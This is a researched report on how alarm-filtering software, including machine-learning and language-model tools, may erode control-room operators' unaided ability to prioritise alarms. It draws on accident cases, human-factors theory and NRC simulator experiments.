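# How AI alarm filtering affects control-room operators' own ability to prioritise alarms

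## What alarm prioritisation involves and how software filters alarms

Alarm filtering is the use of software to decide which alarms a control-room operator sees first, or sees at all. Power stations, chemical plants, waterworks, ships, hospitals and cybersecurity monitoring centres can produce more alarms than the people on shift can deal with. Engineers have been writing programs to filter them since the 1980s. Some newer programs use machine learning, which means they learn how to rank alarms from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer.

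A filter spares operators much of the work of sorting alarms, but it also takes away practice they would otherwise get on every shift, in a skill they may need if the filter fails or an unforeseen fault occurs. No published study appears to have measured operators' unaided ranking of alarms before and after long use of an AI filter, so whether they lose this ability is an open question. The evidence is indirect and comes from theory, simulator experiments, research on how skills fade, reports from working control rooms and accident investigations.

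### Alarms, setpoints and priority levels

*Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), which Brown, O'Hara and Higgins wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how a conventional alarm works. A sensor measures a temperature, pressure or level. An electronic switch compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value engineers have chosen as the limit of normal, and lights a tile on the panel when the measurement passes it. The operator then looks at other instruments to find out what has happened and what to do.

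The American industry standard ISA-18.2, quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), reserves the word "alarm" for a condition "requiring a timely response". A light showing that a pump is running is only status information. Plants blurred this distinction because alarms became easy to add. On the old panel boards, each alarm needed its own tile and wiring, so adding one often meant giving up another. Digital control systems removed that limit in the mid-1980s. An engineer could now create an alarm by typing in a location and a value, and installers got into the habit of putting one near the top and bottom of every variable's range.

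A priority level ranks an alarm against the others. According to the NRC guide, it should reflect how soon the operator must act and how much the condition matters to plant safety. Darlington, a Canadian nuclear station, used four colours to show priority. Priority labels are informative only while few alarms have the top level. Emerson's *alarm management by numbers* gives the usual target as roughly 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Those figures come largely from EEMUA 191, an industry guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA (2024).

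An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrives faster than an operator can deal with it. The engineering consultancy exida puts the threshold at ten or more alarms in ten minutes, compared with Emerson's normal target of one or two. This threshold is a working convention. The NRC guide cites an experiment by Hollywell and Marshall in which operators preferred no more than 15 messages a minute on a screen and missed more of them when the rate was higher. Reading a message takes much less time than acting on it, which probably explains most of the difference between the two figures. According to the guide, it is also doubtful that any raw count captures the burden, since a familiar pattern of 40 alarms can be easier to handle than an unfamiliar group of eight.

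### Why plants began to filter

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania changed the nuclear industry's view of alarms. It began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators in the plant's second unit stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and drained cooling water for two hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted.

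About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel, later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it wasn't giving them any useful information. Many alarms were lit even on ordinary shifts. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that investigated the accident that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

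On 24 July 1994, an explosion hit Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after an electrical storm had disrupted the plant for some hours. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That rate is 25 times exida's threshold for an alarm flood. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the British consultancy Human Reliability, notes that the investigators also listed poor prioritisation and delayed responses among the contributing factors.

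Both cases only partly support showing operators less, although they became standard arguments for it. At Three Mile Island, the commission also blamed training, which had taught the crew to fear too much water in the system more than too little. The panel light for the relief valve showed only that the valve's electric power had gone off, but the crew took this to mean the valve had shut. A shorter alarm list would have helped the crew if it had put the leak at the top, but a program could have done that only if someone had foreseen this combination of readings.

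### The judgements inside prioritisation

Human Reliability divides the response to a single alarm into four stages: the operator notices the signal, diagnoses its cause, chooses a response and carries it out. Prioritisation is harder to define because it involves many alarms at once. It requires at least five judgements, and the Three Mile Island crew had trouble with all of them.

Operators have to decide whether an alarm is real. Sensors fail, and maintenance work sets off alarms that mean nothing. Under one emergency procedure at Three Mile Island, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. The pipe grew far hotter than that during the accident, but a slightly leaking valve had kept it close to 200°F for some time, and the crew attributed the new readings to leftover heat.

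Operators also have to tell causes from consequences. One failed pump can set off dozens of alarms downstream, and responding to those one by one doesn't fix the pump. An online note, *alarm prioritization*, sorts the alarms in a plant upset into those that mark the initiating event, those expected to follow from it, unexpected ones that may point to a further failure, and irrelevant ones. At Three Mile Island, the water level kept rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. The crew read this as a sign of too much water, but steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank.

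An alarm's urgency depends on the state of the plant. Engineers usually assign priorities on the assumption of full-power running. Many of those priorities make no sense during start-up or shutdown, so operators have to re-rank the alarms in their heads. The same applies during an upset. An alarm for high water in a basement sump may be a housekeeping matter when the plant is running normally, but at 4.11 that morning, with reactor pressure falling, it was clear evidence of a leak.

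The fourth judgement is whether an expected alarm or event has failed to occur. No light or horn signals the absence, so to notice it an operator needs to keep anticipating what the plant should do next, for instance that a relief valve which opened at high pressure will close again a few seconds later.

Finally, the operator must decide which actions to take first. This is a different task from ranking the alarms, because the most serious problem may have no quick remedy, while a minor step may gain an hour. The Three Mile Island crew cut back the emergency injection pumps early on. The investigating commission thought the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the crew had left the pumps running or closed the backup valve behind the one that had stuck.

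Independent prioritisation, meaning doing all this without the software's ranking, therefore takes several abilities. Software may take over some of them completely and leave others almost entirely to the operator, so any loss of skill could well be uneven.

### What the software does to alarms

Software starts processing signals before any of them counts as an alarm. The NRC guide describes a first step that discards blips and electrical noise, and a second that compares related sensors and discards readings from broken ones. Together, these steps handle much of the task of judging whether an alarm is real. Few people object to them, although they too take away operators' practice at doubting an instrument.

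What remains goes through rules that assess how much each alarm matters. The guide sorts these into four classes.

*Nuisance processing* removes alarms that are irrelevant to safety in the plant's current state. Low pressure is normal during reactor startup and cold shutdown, so the software removes the low-pressure alarm in those states but keeps it at full power. The method is also common outside the nuclear industry. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes "state-based" alarms whose setpoints and priorities change when equipment goes from running to stopped.

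*Redundant-alarm processing* removes alarms that are true but appear to add nothing. For example, when the water level in a steam generator passes its "high-high" setpoint, the software suppresses the earlier "high" alarm. Honeywell's *SYNOPSIS* of a 1997 engineering colloquium reports that engineers at Sizewell, a British nuclear station with four parallel sets of reactor protection equipment, cut 696 alarms to 233 by allowing only one alarm per cause. It adds that the operators were used to a busy alarm display and resisted the reductions. They may have had a reason beyond habit, since the NRC guide warns that operators use these supposedly surplus alarms to confirm that the first one is true, which they can't do if they see only the alarm for the cause.

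*Significance processing* removes true alarms that matter less than another current event. For example, if a reactor fails to shut down when it should, the software can hide minor disturbances on the steam side of the plant or lower their priority. The program is then comparing the importance of alarms, which is the central task in prioritisation.

*Alarm generation* adds messages. The software may recognise a pattern of alarms and name the likely event behind it, or it may raise an alarm because something expected has not happened, for example when the control rods have not all reached the bottom of the reactor within a set time after a shutdown. This helps with the judgement that people find hardest to make under load. However, the guide notes that it also adds to the worst problem with alarm systems, which is too many messages.

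### Three ways to deliver the result

A designer has to choose what happens to an alarm that the software classifies as unimportant. Engineers use the terms for these options loosely and often call all of them "filtering". "Pre-filtering" is a safer umbrella term for any step that removes, hides or ranks alarms before the operator attends to them.

| Method | What the operator can see | Main cost, according to the NRC |
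|---|---|---|
| Filtering (strict sense) | Only the alarms that the software keeps | The designer may remove information that is useful for another purpose |
| Suppression | The kept alarms, with the others available on request | Finding the hidden alarms is extra work |
| Dynamic prioritisation | Every alarm, with a rank that changes as conditions change | Less important messages remain on display and can distract |

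The choice of method matters more for an operator's skill than the percentage of alarms removed. Strict filtering removes alarms entirely, so operators can't practise prioritising them. Suppression keeps them one or two clicks away, but operators may not open them in a busy hour. Dynamic prioritisation lets operators compare the software's order with their own, but doesn't require them to look past the top of the list. The NRC considered the choice between the methods unsettled, and its study of display, processing and availability compared suppression with dynamic prioritisation in simulator trials with professional crews.

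Operators may not see every alarm even at a plant with no deliberate filter. At Pickering B, another Canadian station, alarm messages filled two screens in order of arrival. When both were full, new messages overwrote the oldest, which operators could then find only on a printout. In a long flood, messages about the latest consequences therefore replaced the earlier ones about the cause.

### What machine learning and language models change

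Alarm ranking that adapts to events is older than machine learning. *Functional relationship-based alarm processing system*, from the contractor EG&G Idaho, describes software that continually updates each alarm's importance using four written relationships. An alarm can be a milder version of another on the same measurement, be the direct cause of another, call for a response from the plant within a set time, or be expected in the present conditions and therefore unimportant. *Practical alarm filtering* reports that a patented filter, first installed in a nuclear plant, cut alarm messages in a chemical facility by 90%. The filter was written in LISP, the programming language of early AI research, so an "AI alarm filter" can be a set of hand-written rules.

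Anyone who reads a rule such as "suppress the high-level alarm when the high-high alarm is active" can work out which alarm will disappear and when, and an operator can learn the rule and allow for it. A machine-learning system instead derives its ranking from records of past alarms. Its developers supply these records with some measure of importance, such as what happened to the plant afterwards or which alarms operators acted on first. The system adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until its scores match the records, and then scores new alarms. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, but it depends on what the records contain, and well-run plants have few serious accidents in their logs. Where the records consist of operators' own choices, operators rank fewer alarms themselves once the system is in service, which leaves less human ranking for the next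 version to learn from.

A second change is prediction. A conventional alarm sounds when a measurement reaches its setpoint, whereas a predictive alarm uses the trend to estimate when that will happen. If a tank is 70% full, the limit is 90% and the level is rising by two percentage points a minute, the operator can have ten minutes' warning. Learned models make such forecasts from many measurements at once. The operator gains time but loses a simple check. With a conventional alarm, they can look at the gauge and see that the value has passed its limit. With a forecast, the gauge still reads normal, so they must either trust the model or work out how the plant will behave themselves, which is most of the work the forecast was meant to save.

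Language models can turn a flood of alarms into a short written account of the probable cause and the relevant procedure. The note *alarm prioritization* describes matching active alarms to the known signatures of plant upsets, and highlighting those that do not fit, as valuable. The main risk it identifies is "vacuous" prioritisation, a tidy list with generic priority labels. A fluent explanation can also differ from the calculation that produced the ranking, so reading it is a poor substitute for reading a rule. This matters for skill because operators might keep learning from the software if they can follow why one alarm outranks another, but they have much less to learn from a ranking alone or a plausible story about it.

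### Three harms that people often run together

"Over-reliance" on alarm filters covers at least three problems, though critics tend to speak of it as one. An imaginary plant shows how they differ. When its cooling pump begins to fail, a low-flow alarm comes first, followed by a string of high-temperature alarms from the equipment the pump should be cooling.

If the filter wrongly treats the low flow as part of a planned pump changeover and deletes the alarm, even the most skilled and sceptical operator would miss it because it never appeared. The fault lies in the filter's rule or model, and engineers can look for it by replaying old alarm logs through the filter, with no operator present.

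Suppose the software leaves a pump's low-flow alarm on the screen but ranks it thirtieth, and the operator reads only the first five entries. This is automation bias, in which a person misses what an aid fails to flag, or follows its wrong advice, because they trust it. The operator's own ability to prioritise may be intact, in which case they would go straight to the pump if the same alarms were listed in time order. Automation bias can appear in someone's first week with a new tool, and a warning that the tool is unreliable may reduce it the same day.

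When the filter is down for maintenance, every alarm appears on the screen unranked, and the operator has no advice to trust. An operator who would have picked out the low flow five years ago may now start on the temperature alarms and work through them one at a time. This decline in skill is the subject of this report. It builds up over months or years, and normal operation hides it because the operator's results look as good as ever, or better, while the filter works well. Switching the filter off reveals the decline but does not restore the skill.

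The three can make one another worse. An operator who can no longer rank alarms has little basis for doubting the software's ranking, which deepens the automation bias. That operator is also less likely to notice that the filter has hidden something. The three can look identical in an accident report, because investigators may find only that nobody acted on an important alarm. To isolate the loss of skill, researchers would have to score how operators rank unfiltered alarms in a simulator, then repeat the test after the operators had worked with the filter for a long time.

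Even that test would detect only skill decay, the loss of a skill a person once had. A trainee who joins after the filter is installed may never learn to rank alarms. Researchers call this non-acquisition, and the test would miss it because such a trainee has no earlier score for comparison. Detecting it requires comparing people who trained with the filter to people who trained without it, and the second group shrinks as operators retire.

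## Theory: why filtering might erode the skill, and why it might not

The theory that filters erode skill goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about plants where a computer runs the process and a person stands by to take over. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hard cases without the routine work that used to prepare people for them. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

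The argument depends on the claims that people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by using what they know and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge was writing about automatic control in general and offered more argument than measurement. Bainbridge's few remarks on alarms support both sides. Bainbridge thought that operators of a large plant needed alarms, and preferably some analysis of them, to find the faulty part quickly. But Bainbridge also thought that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, so the most successful automated systems, which give operators less of this practice, may need the most spending on training.

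An alarm filter makes the control room quieter, so the argument should apply to it. A quieter room could make operators worse at ranking alarms in four main ways.

### Fewer comparisons to make

The simplest reason filtering might erode the skill is loss of practice. When the software removes alarms, operators compare fewer of them, use the knowledge behind those comparisons less, and become slower or less accurate at ranking. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers on people working with automation and describe the same sequence, in which successful automation leads people to rely on the system and they then lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity.

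Filtering could reduce operators' practice at prioritising by a larger proportion than it reduces alarms. With n alarms, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which an operator could judge which alarm matters more. Twenty simultaneous alarms make 190 pairs. If a filter leaves five alarms, only 10 pairs remain, so a 75% cut in alarms removes about 95% of the possible comparisons.

These are opportunities to practise, and counting them doesn't measure how much operators learn from them. Operators don't take most of them. Someone who wants only the most urgent alarm can go down the list, comparing each alarm with the most urgent so far. That takes 19 comparisons with 20 alarms and four with five, so filtering from 20 to five cuts the comparisons by 79%. Experts may make fewer still. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1972 study of a skilled operator who,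 when seven alarms came up at once, never seemed to use more than four of them and often used only one.

Operators also learn more from some comparisons than from others. Filtering out 15 repeats of a known nuisance alarm removes 180 pairs, but operators would have learned almost nothing from them. They lose more when a filter separates the cause of an upset from its consequences, even if it removes fewer pairs, because those pairs are more instructive.

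Employers can add to the loss of skill by paying for less practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation that pays to keep its staff practised at checking work alongside an automated checker. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds to the number of errors caught while it is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker caught 99.3% of errors in normal running but 21.5% when the checker first failed. The organisation with the weakest checker caught 86.8% in normal running and 75% when it first failed.

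The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because a better checker lowers their expected costs overall. Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how large it would be in a real control room. The control-room equivalent would be a manager who drops training for alarm floods because the filter has made floods rare.

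### Alarms whose outcome nobody sees

Practice improves judgement only if people find out whether they were right. An operator who dismisses an alarm learns a little about it if nothing happens, and more if the pump room then floods. Filtering in the strict sense prevents both lessons, because the operator never sees the alarm and so makes no judgement to compare with the outcome. After some years, they may know the displayed alarms well but have no idea which of the hidden ones were harmless.

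Operators in unfiltered rooms do pick up this kind of knowledge. One told the researcher Neville Stanton that "a lot of alarms are irrelevant, so we ignore them". In Stanton's *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis*, which draws on interviews and observation in industrial plants, only about 1% of signals counted as genuine alarms, meaning they were unexpected, urgent and harmful to neglect. Operators could still use the other 99% as cues to proceed with an action or stop, or compare them with instrument readings.

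However, operators can also learn bad habits from exposure to alarms. After several false alarms from the same sensor, they tend to assume the next one is false too, according to Stanton and Harrison's paper. Feedback in an unfiltered room is also patchy. The same paper cites a study of a fertiliser plant where only 7% of alarms led to any action. Nobody may have followed up many of the others closely enough to learn whether ignoring them was wise, and a filter cannot remove feedback that operators were not getting.

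### Events without their sequence

Alarms that follow from a fault still carry information about it. When a cooling pump fails, the temperature alarms downstream come up in a certain order and at certain intervals. An operator who has watched this several times knows how fast the trouble spreads and will notice if the third alarm comes before the second. A filter that classes the later alarms as redundant shows only the low-flow alarm at the pump. The crew may fix the pump sooner, but it learns less about how the plant behaves. If the filter is unavailable years later, the crew may mistake the same alarms for unrelated problems.

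*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) gives some support to the first part of this chain. An expected alarm can confirm operators' idea of what is going wrong, and a list in time order preserves the order of the alarms, which a lit panel does not. In the earlier paper, Stanton compared ways of displaying alarms on a process simulator and found that text lists gave the best performance overall, possibly in part because they show the order of events. Operators can also use an alarm's position to identify it. Stanton heard of a short-sighted operator who couldn't read the tiles on the alarm panel but had learned what the regular ones meant from where they were.

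People may also learn less from a tidier display, though this is more speculative. Bainbridge cited memory research suggesting that people remember material better when they have to work out what it means, and wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they didn't need to think. If that is right, operators will retain less about an event when a filter explains it better.

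Missing context is a problem for the software as well. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) describe three ways of understanding data overload. The first treats it as clutter, and the remedy is to display less. The second treats it as too much work for the time available, and a machine can take some of it over. The third, which they favour, is that nobody knows beforehand which data will turn out to be informative, because the meaning of an item depends on the other data around it, on what is normal and on what the person is trying to do.

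A serious objection to filters is that a designer has to decide in advance what to hide, but an alarm's importance can depend on what the crew is about to do. Suppose a crew plans to switch to a standby pump in ten minutes. A minor alarm on that pump is now the most important one in the room, but the filter ranks it near the bottom because only the operators know about the plan.

Woods and colleagues illustrate their point with a radio telescope in Ohio. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman was reading a printout of signal strengths, saw the characters 6EQUJ5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" beside them. An outsider would see a mass of letters and digits, but Ehman knew that each character stood for a 12-second reading, that nearly everything on such pages was blank or a low number, and that this rise and fall matched the pattern the telescope would record as a fixed point in the sky passed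 overhead. A computer had already converted the signals into a form that people could scan and left the reader to pick out what mattered, so the example is not an argument against software. Woods and colleagues stress that such reading requires a great investment in expertise, including practice with the particular display. Operators lose that practice when a filter picks out the important items for them.

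### Recruits who never learn

Bainbridge also raised the problem of operators never acquiring the skills in the first place. In 1983 there was some concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

A recruit who joins after the plant has installed an alarm filter would see short lists with the likely cause at the top. They would learn to act on the top item, which nearly always works, and they would qualify because ordinary shifts test nothing else. For some years, a colleague who remembers the unfiltered panel could help when the list is wrong, but that colleague would eventually retire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people who delegate work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, may never build the basic skills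 they would need to step in.

This loss would be harder to repair than the fading of an old skill, because a recruit has no old skill to revive. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, describes de-skilling as in principle the simplest to fix of the failures it considers, by bringing back the practice.

Recruits who start work with a filter may never learn to rank alarms. This explanation, non-acquisition, requires fewer assumptions about memory than the other mechanisms do, because no learned skill has to fade. But it does depend on recruits normally learning to rank alarms mainly on shift. If a plant teaches ranking thoroughly in a simulator, the filter in the control room may not matter much.

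### What silence tells an operator

An operator who uses an alarm filter also has to judge how far to trust it. The standard model for analysing this, from *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), treats the machine and the person as two detectors in series. Each receives noisy evidence about the plant and has its own sensitivity and threshold.

Sensitivity is how well a detector's evidence separates a fault from normal running. In the simplest version, it is the distance between the average evidence in the two conditions, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is how strong the evidence has to be before the detector reports a fault. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, and it doesn't change the sensitivity. In the alarm setting, the machine reports first, then the operator examines the evidence and confirms or rejects the report.

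A fault that the operator would find only through an alert has to be caught by the machine and then confirmed by the operator. If their errors were independent, a machine that catches 95% of faults and an operator who confirms 90% of those would together catch 85.5%. Sorkin and Woods assumed that the machine's and operator's evidence is partly correlated, as it would be if both depended on some of the same instruments. Designers usually set the machine's threshold for its own best balance of catches and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, because their joint performance also depends on how the operator checks alerts, which is affected by workload.

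Their analysis treats the operator's sensitivity as fixed. Under the theory of skill loss, that sensitivity may decline over the years, and faster if the operator works with a better machine.

When the filter misses a fault, the operator gets no alert. The chance that a fault has occurred during a silent hour depends on the kind of fault. Suppose the chance of a fault in any hour is 1 in 1,000 and the filter never raises a false alarm. In a million hours there will be about 1,000 faults. If all of them are familiar and the filter catches 99%, it misses 10 and is silent for 999,010 hours, so the chance of a fault during a silent hour is about 1 in 100,000. If all the faults are novel and the filter catches half of them, it misses 500 and is silent for 999,500 hours, so the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

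The absence of an alarm is 50 times as dangerous with novel faults as with familiar ones, but the screen looks the same in both cases. Operators can't easily learn the difference from experience, because even with novel faults, they will be right to trust the absence of an alarm 1,999 times out of 2,000.

Real plants have both familiar and novel faults. If 900 of the 1,000 faults are familiar and 100 are novel, the same filter misses nine familiar faults and 50 novel ones, so about 85% of the missed faults are novel. At these catch rates, most missed faults are novel whenever more than about one fault in 50 is novel. Operators would therefore need their own judgement mainly for events unlike the ones they see every week. This makes any loss of skill more serious, but it also weakens the argument from practice, because ranking familiar alarms every day may not prepare operators well for a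 novel fault.

### The case that filters do little harm

According to the opposing theory, operators without a filter get little practice at prioritising, because when alarms come quickly they skim and silence them instead. In the minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, alarms arrived every 2.4 seconds. At that rate 20 alarms arrive in 48 seconds, and comparing every pair would take about four comparisons a second, which no one can do. Stanton's 1994 chapter says that in busy periods operators are likely to press the "accept" key repeatedly without reading the messages. Sometimes they accept an alarm only to stop the noise.

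On this view, operators learn almost nothing from an alarm flood, so they lose little when a filter prevents one. Woods and colleagues quote a ground controller who recalled that, after lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, all the alarm lights came on and were "absolutely no help at all".

An experiment by Stanton and colleagues suggests that the speed at which alarms arrive affects detection more than the share of them that matter. They asked 45 volunteers, none of them control-room staff, to pick out target messages from a scrolling list of power-station alarms while also matching rotated shapes. The messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. The share of targets made no detectable difference. The volunteers did worse at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ reliably from each other. With only five people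 in each of the nine groups, the experiment could have missed modest effects. If the result holds, a filter helps people to detect alarms mainly by slowing the rate at which messages arrive. Once that rate is manageable, removing more alarms would bring little further benefit but would still reduce practice.

A shorter list might also free attention for diagnosis, which teaches operators how causes and consequences are connected. People tend to deal with one fault at a time, even when a later one is more serious, a habit researchers call cognitive lockup. One operator told Stanton about struggling with a problem for perhaps 45 minutes before finding that a more important one had developed unnoticed. A good ranking could have alerted the operator to the second problem earlier.

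*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book that Woods wrote with three colleagues, explains that people whose attention keeps jumping between signals may never form a coherent picture of the situation, while people whose attention never shifts may stay fixed on a first diagnosis that has become wrong. Software that holds back minor alarms helps prevent the first problem, but it can contribute to the second if it also holds back the alarm that should have changed the operator's mind.

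Some evidence in Bainbridge's own paper favours automation under heavy load. In one study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth during abnormal environmental conditions but planning more during an aircraft emergency, apparently because the autopilot had freed them from flying by hand. Operators with an alarm filter might likewise think less on a moderately busy shift but have more time to think in a crisis.

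Woods's 1995 work on directed attention suggests a way to get some of this relief without handing over the ranking. Woods treats an alarm as an attempt to redirect someone who is already busy. Sarter (2005), in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing in Support of Preattentive Reference*, describes the paradox that an uninformative alarm creates, in which operators have to interrupt their work to find out whether they should have interrupted it. Woods proposed signals that people can notice while doing something else, that give some idea of what the interruption means, and that people can evaluate without their full attention.

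Sarter describes an experiment with 48 people doing a demanding air traffic control task. Those who automatically received information about the urgency and type of waiting tasks did better at the main job than the others. Such cues inform operators' decisions but leave the decisions to them, whereas a filter that shows an alarm only when its own score is high enough decides for them. The experiment measured performance with the cues available, so any effect on skill has to be inferred.

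Supporters of filters can also point out that more human checking doesn't always improve results. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security operations centre in which software raises alerts and analysts confirm or reject them. When analysts could review only 12% of the alerts, the centre detected 97.1% of attacks. When they reviewed every alert, it detected 88.5%, because they wrongly rejected one genuine attack in ten, though the false-alarm rate also fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. This is a good argument against having tired people recheck every alert. It doesn't settle whether filtering erodes skill, because the model fixes the analysts' accuracy at 90% however much they practise.

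The two theories concern different parts of the working day, so they conflict less than they seem to. During an alarm flood, operators get little useful practice at prioritising, so a filter takes little away. On a calm shift, with one or two alarms every ten minutes, they have time to investigate each alarm and see what happens. A filter that is always on removes some of those alarms too. The erosion theory is therefore most plausible for filters that are always on, and the opposing theory for filters that start only when alarms exceed a set rate.

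### Observations that would tell the theories apart

The two theories predict different results from a simulator test with the filter switched off. If filters erode skill, operators who have worked behind one should do worse than comparable operators who haven't, and the gap should widen the longer they have worked that way. The opposing theory predicts no gap, or even an advantage for the filter's users, because they have had time to follow more alarms through to the end. Twenty alarms over ten minutes would give operators time to use their judgement, but at the Milford Haven rate both groups would probably fail and researchers would learn very little.

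Researchers would need to score sensitivity separately from the threshold. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that signal detection theory provides independent measures of the two and works for a person, a machine or both together. In Gan and Gan's example, staff caught 21.5% of errors when the checker failed, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With the same skill, they could catch 50.6% by accepting a 20% false-alarm rate. A researcher who compared only the catch rates would mistake the lower threshold for better judgement.

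The mechanisms also predict different patterns of error. If lost feedback is the cause, operators should misjudge mainly the types of alarm that the filter hides, and rank the others as well as before. To test for lost context, researchers could present the same alarms once in their true order and once shuffled. Operators who have learned how faults spread should do better with the true order, while those who never learned this should do about the same with both.

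The claim about freed attention can also be tested, because control systems log which screens an operator opens. If shorter lists lead to better diagnosis, the logs should show operators looking at more of the trends and instruments behind each remaining alarm. If operators spend the time on paperwork or other duties instead, the filter may still be worth having, but it won't make up for lost practice.

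A comparison over time has to rule out other changes. Doctors who had become used to AI assistance in colonoscopy found fewer growths when they worked without it, but critics objected that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this and other problems. In a control room, new equipment or a change of crew could similarly mislead researchers.

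A company with several similar plants could avoid much of this difficulty by randomly assigning each plant a filter that is always on or one that starts only during an alarm flood, then testing the crews each year without the filter. If everyday practice maintains the skill, the crews with the always-on filter should come to score lower than the others.

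## Simulator experiments on filtered and prioritised alarms

Researchers have tested alarm filters in simulators since the early 1980s, mostly to find out whether crews handle a plant upset better with a filter. The tests described here did not track operators' skill over time, but they do show how much a filter helps, a benefit to weigh against any loss of skill. They also show how operators manage when every alarm reaches the screen.

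*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* reports the most detailed of these experiments, which O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) ran for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Six crews and eight alarm designs

Twelve volunteer operators from the Loviisa nuclear station in Finland took part in the tests at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. They had about ten years of control-room experience on average and worked in pairs, one looking after the reactor and the other the turbine side. The tests used a full-mission simulator, which is a working control room driven by a model of the whole plant. The model closely resembled Loviisa, but the screens were new to the operators, so they first had a day of classes and at least two days of practice.

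The NRC team varied how many alarms the software filtered out. At the lowest setting, crews received every alarm. A moderate setting filtered out nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about 50%, and the strongest setting also filtered out redundant alarms, which cut it by about 75%. Some designs suppressed the filtered alarms without permanently deleting them, and others used dynamic prioritisation, which in this experiment moved them to separate screens with no audible alert.

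The team also varied the display. The first version showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles across eight screens. The second showed the key alarms as a small set of tiles and the rest in a scrolling message list. The third showed alarms within diagrams of the plant, with the message list beside them.

Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the team chose eight. Each crew completed 16 trials of 30 to 45 minutes, with one simple scenario and one complex one for each design. The problems included a turbine shutdown, oil in the compressed-air system and a small leak of reactor coolant.

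To score a crew, experts worked out what ideal operators would notice and do in each scenario, and in what order. An observer then ticked off these steps during the trial. The score was roughly the percentage of the ideal that the crew achieved, with important steps counting for more. The team also compared plant measurements, such as reactor pressure, with the values that good handling would produce. Three times in each trial, they stopped the simulator, blanked the screens and asked the operators what had just happened, what was happening now and what would happen next.

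### Small effects on performance, strong preferences

All six crews detected the disturbances and dealt with them, and the NRC team found no effect of alarm design on the state of the plant. Filtering did affect the crews' task scores. With the display that combined tiles and a message list, crews averaged 76 when the software cut alarms by 75% and 68 when it cut them by 50%, but they did about as well with no filtering as with the 75% cut. If filtering had been helping, the scores should have risen with each step. On the tile-only display, cutting the alarms by half made no detectable difference.

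Some of the differences are probably flukes, because the team made many comparisons and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. The usual limit is 5%.

In one of the statistically stronger results, operators answered questions about the situation better early in a scenario if the software had suppressed the minor alarms than if it had moved them to other screens. Late in the scenario, they answered worse with the alarms suppressed. The late result fits the theory that people lose track of a developing event when they can't see the alarms that follow from it. However, the theory doesn't explain the early advantage, and the team found no matching drop in the crews' performance.

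Operators also rated how much skill and concentration each scenario took. With every alarm shown on the tiles, the average rating was 4.8 for simple scenarios and 6.2 for complex ones. When the software suppressed about half the alarms, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. The filter made complex scenarios feel slightly easier but simple ones harder, perhaps because the extra alarms were useful when there were few enough to read. Some operators suggested afterwards that it may be better to have all the alarms during normal running and small disturbances, even though many would be irrelevant.

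The operators' preferences differed much more clearly between conditions than their scores did. Ten of the 12 liked the 75% reduction best, and all 12 ranked no filtering last. Ten also preferred suppression to dynamic prioritisation. They said the list of low-priority alarms contained little useful information and worried that someone in a hurry might read the wrong list.

They did not want the software to delete alarms, though. After a reactor shutdown, operators expect a certain set of alarms and use them to check that the shutdown is going as it should. If the software deletes those alarms, operators can't notice when one that should have occurred is missing.

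Several operators also worried that the strongest setting might hide something important. One said he wanted the maximum reduction only if the logic was 100% correct. The operators did not identify any important alarm that the filter had hidden in the 16 scenarios. That is reassuring about the filter's rules, but experts wrote the scenarios in advance, so they are a weak test of events that nobody foresaw.

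### How the crews worked around the alarms

O'Hara and colleagues concluded that the small effects were real. All the alarm designs were good, the control room offered plenty of other information, and the operators changed where they looked. When alarms became numerous, many operators stopped using the message list and used only the tiles. One operator said that once he had recognised a disturbance, he stopped using the alarm system and turned to the process diagrams. If crews made this switch before the alarms piled up, filtering could do little to help them.

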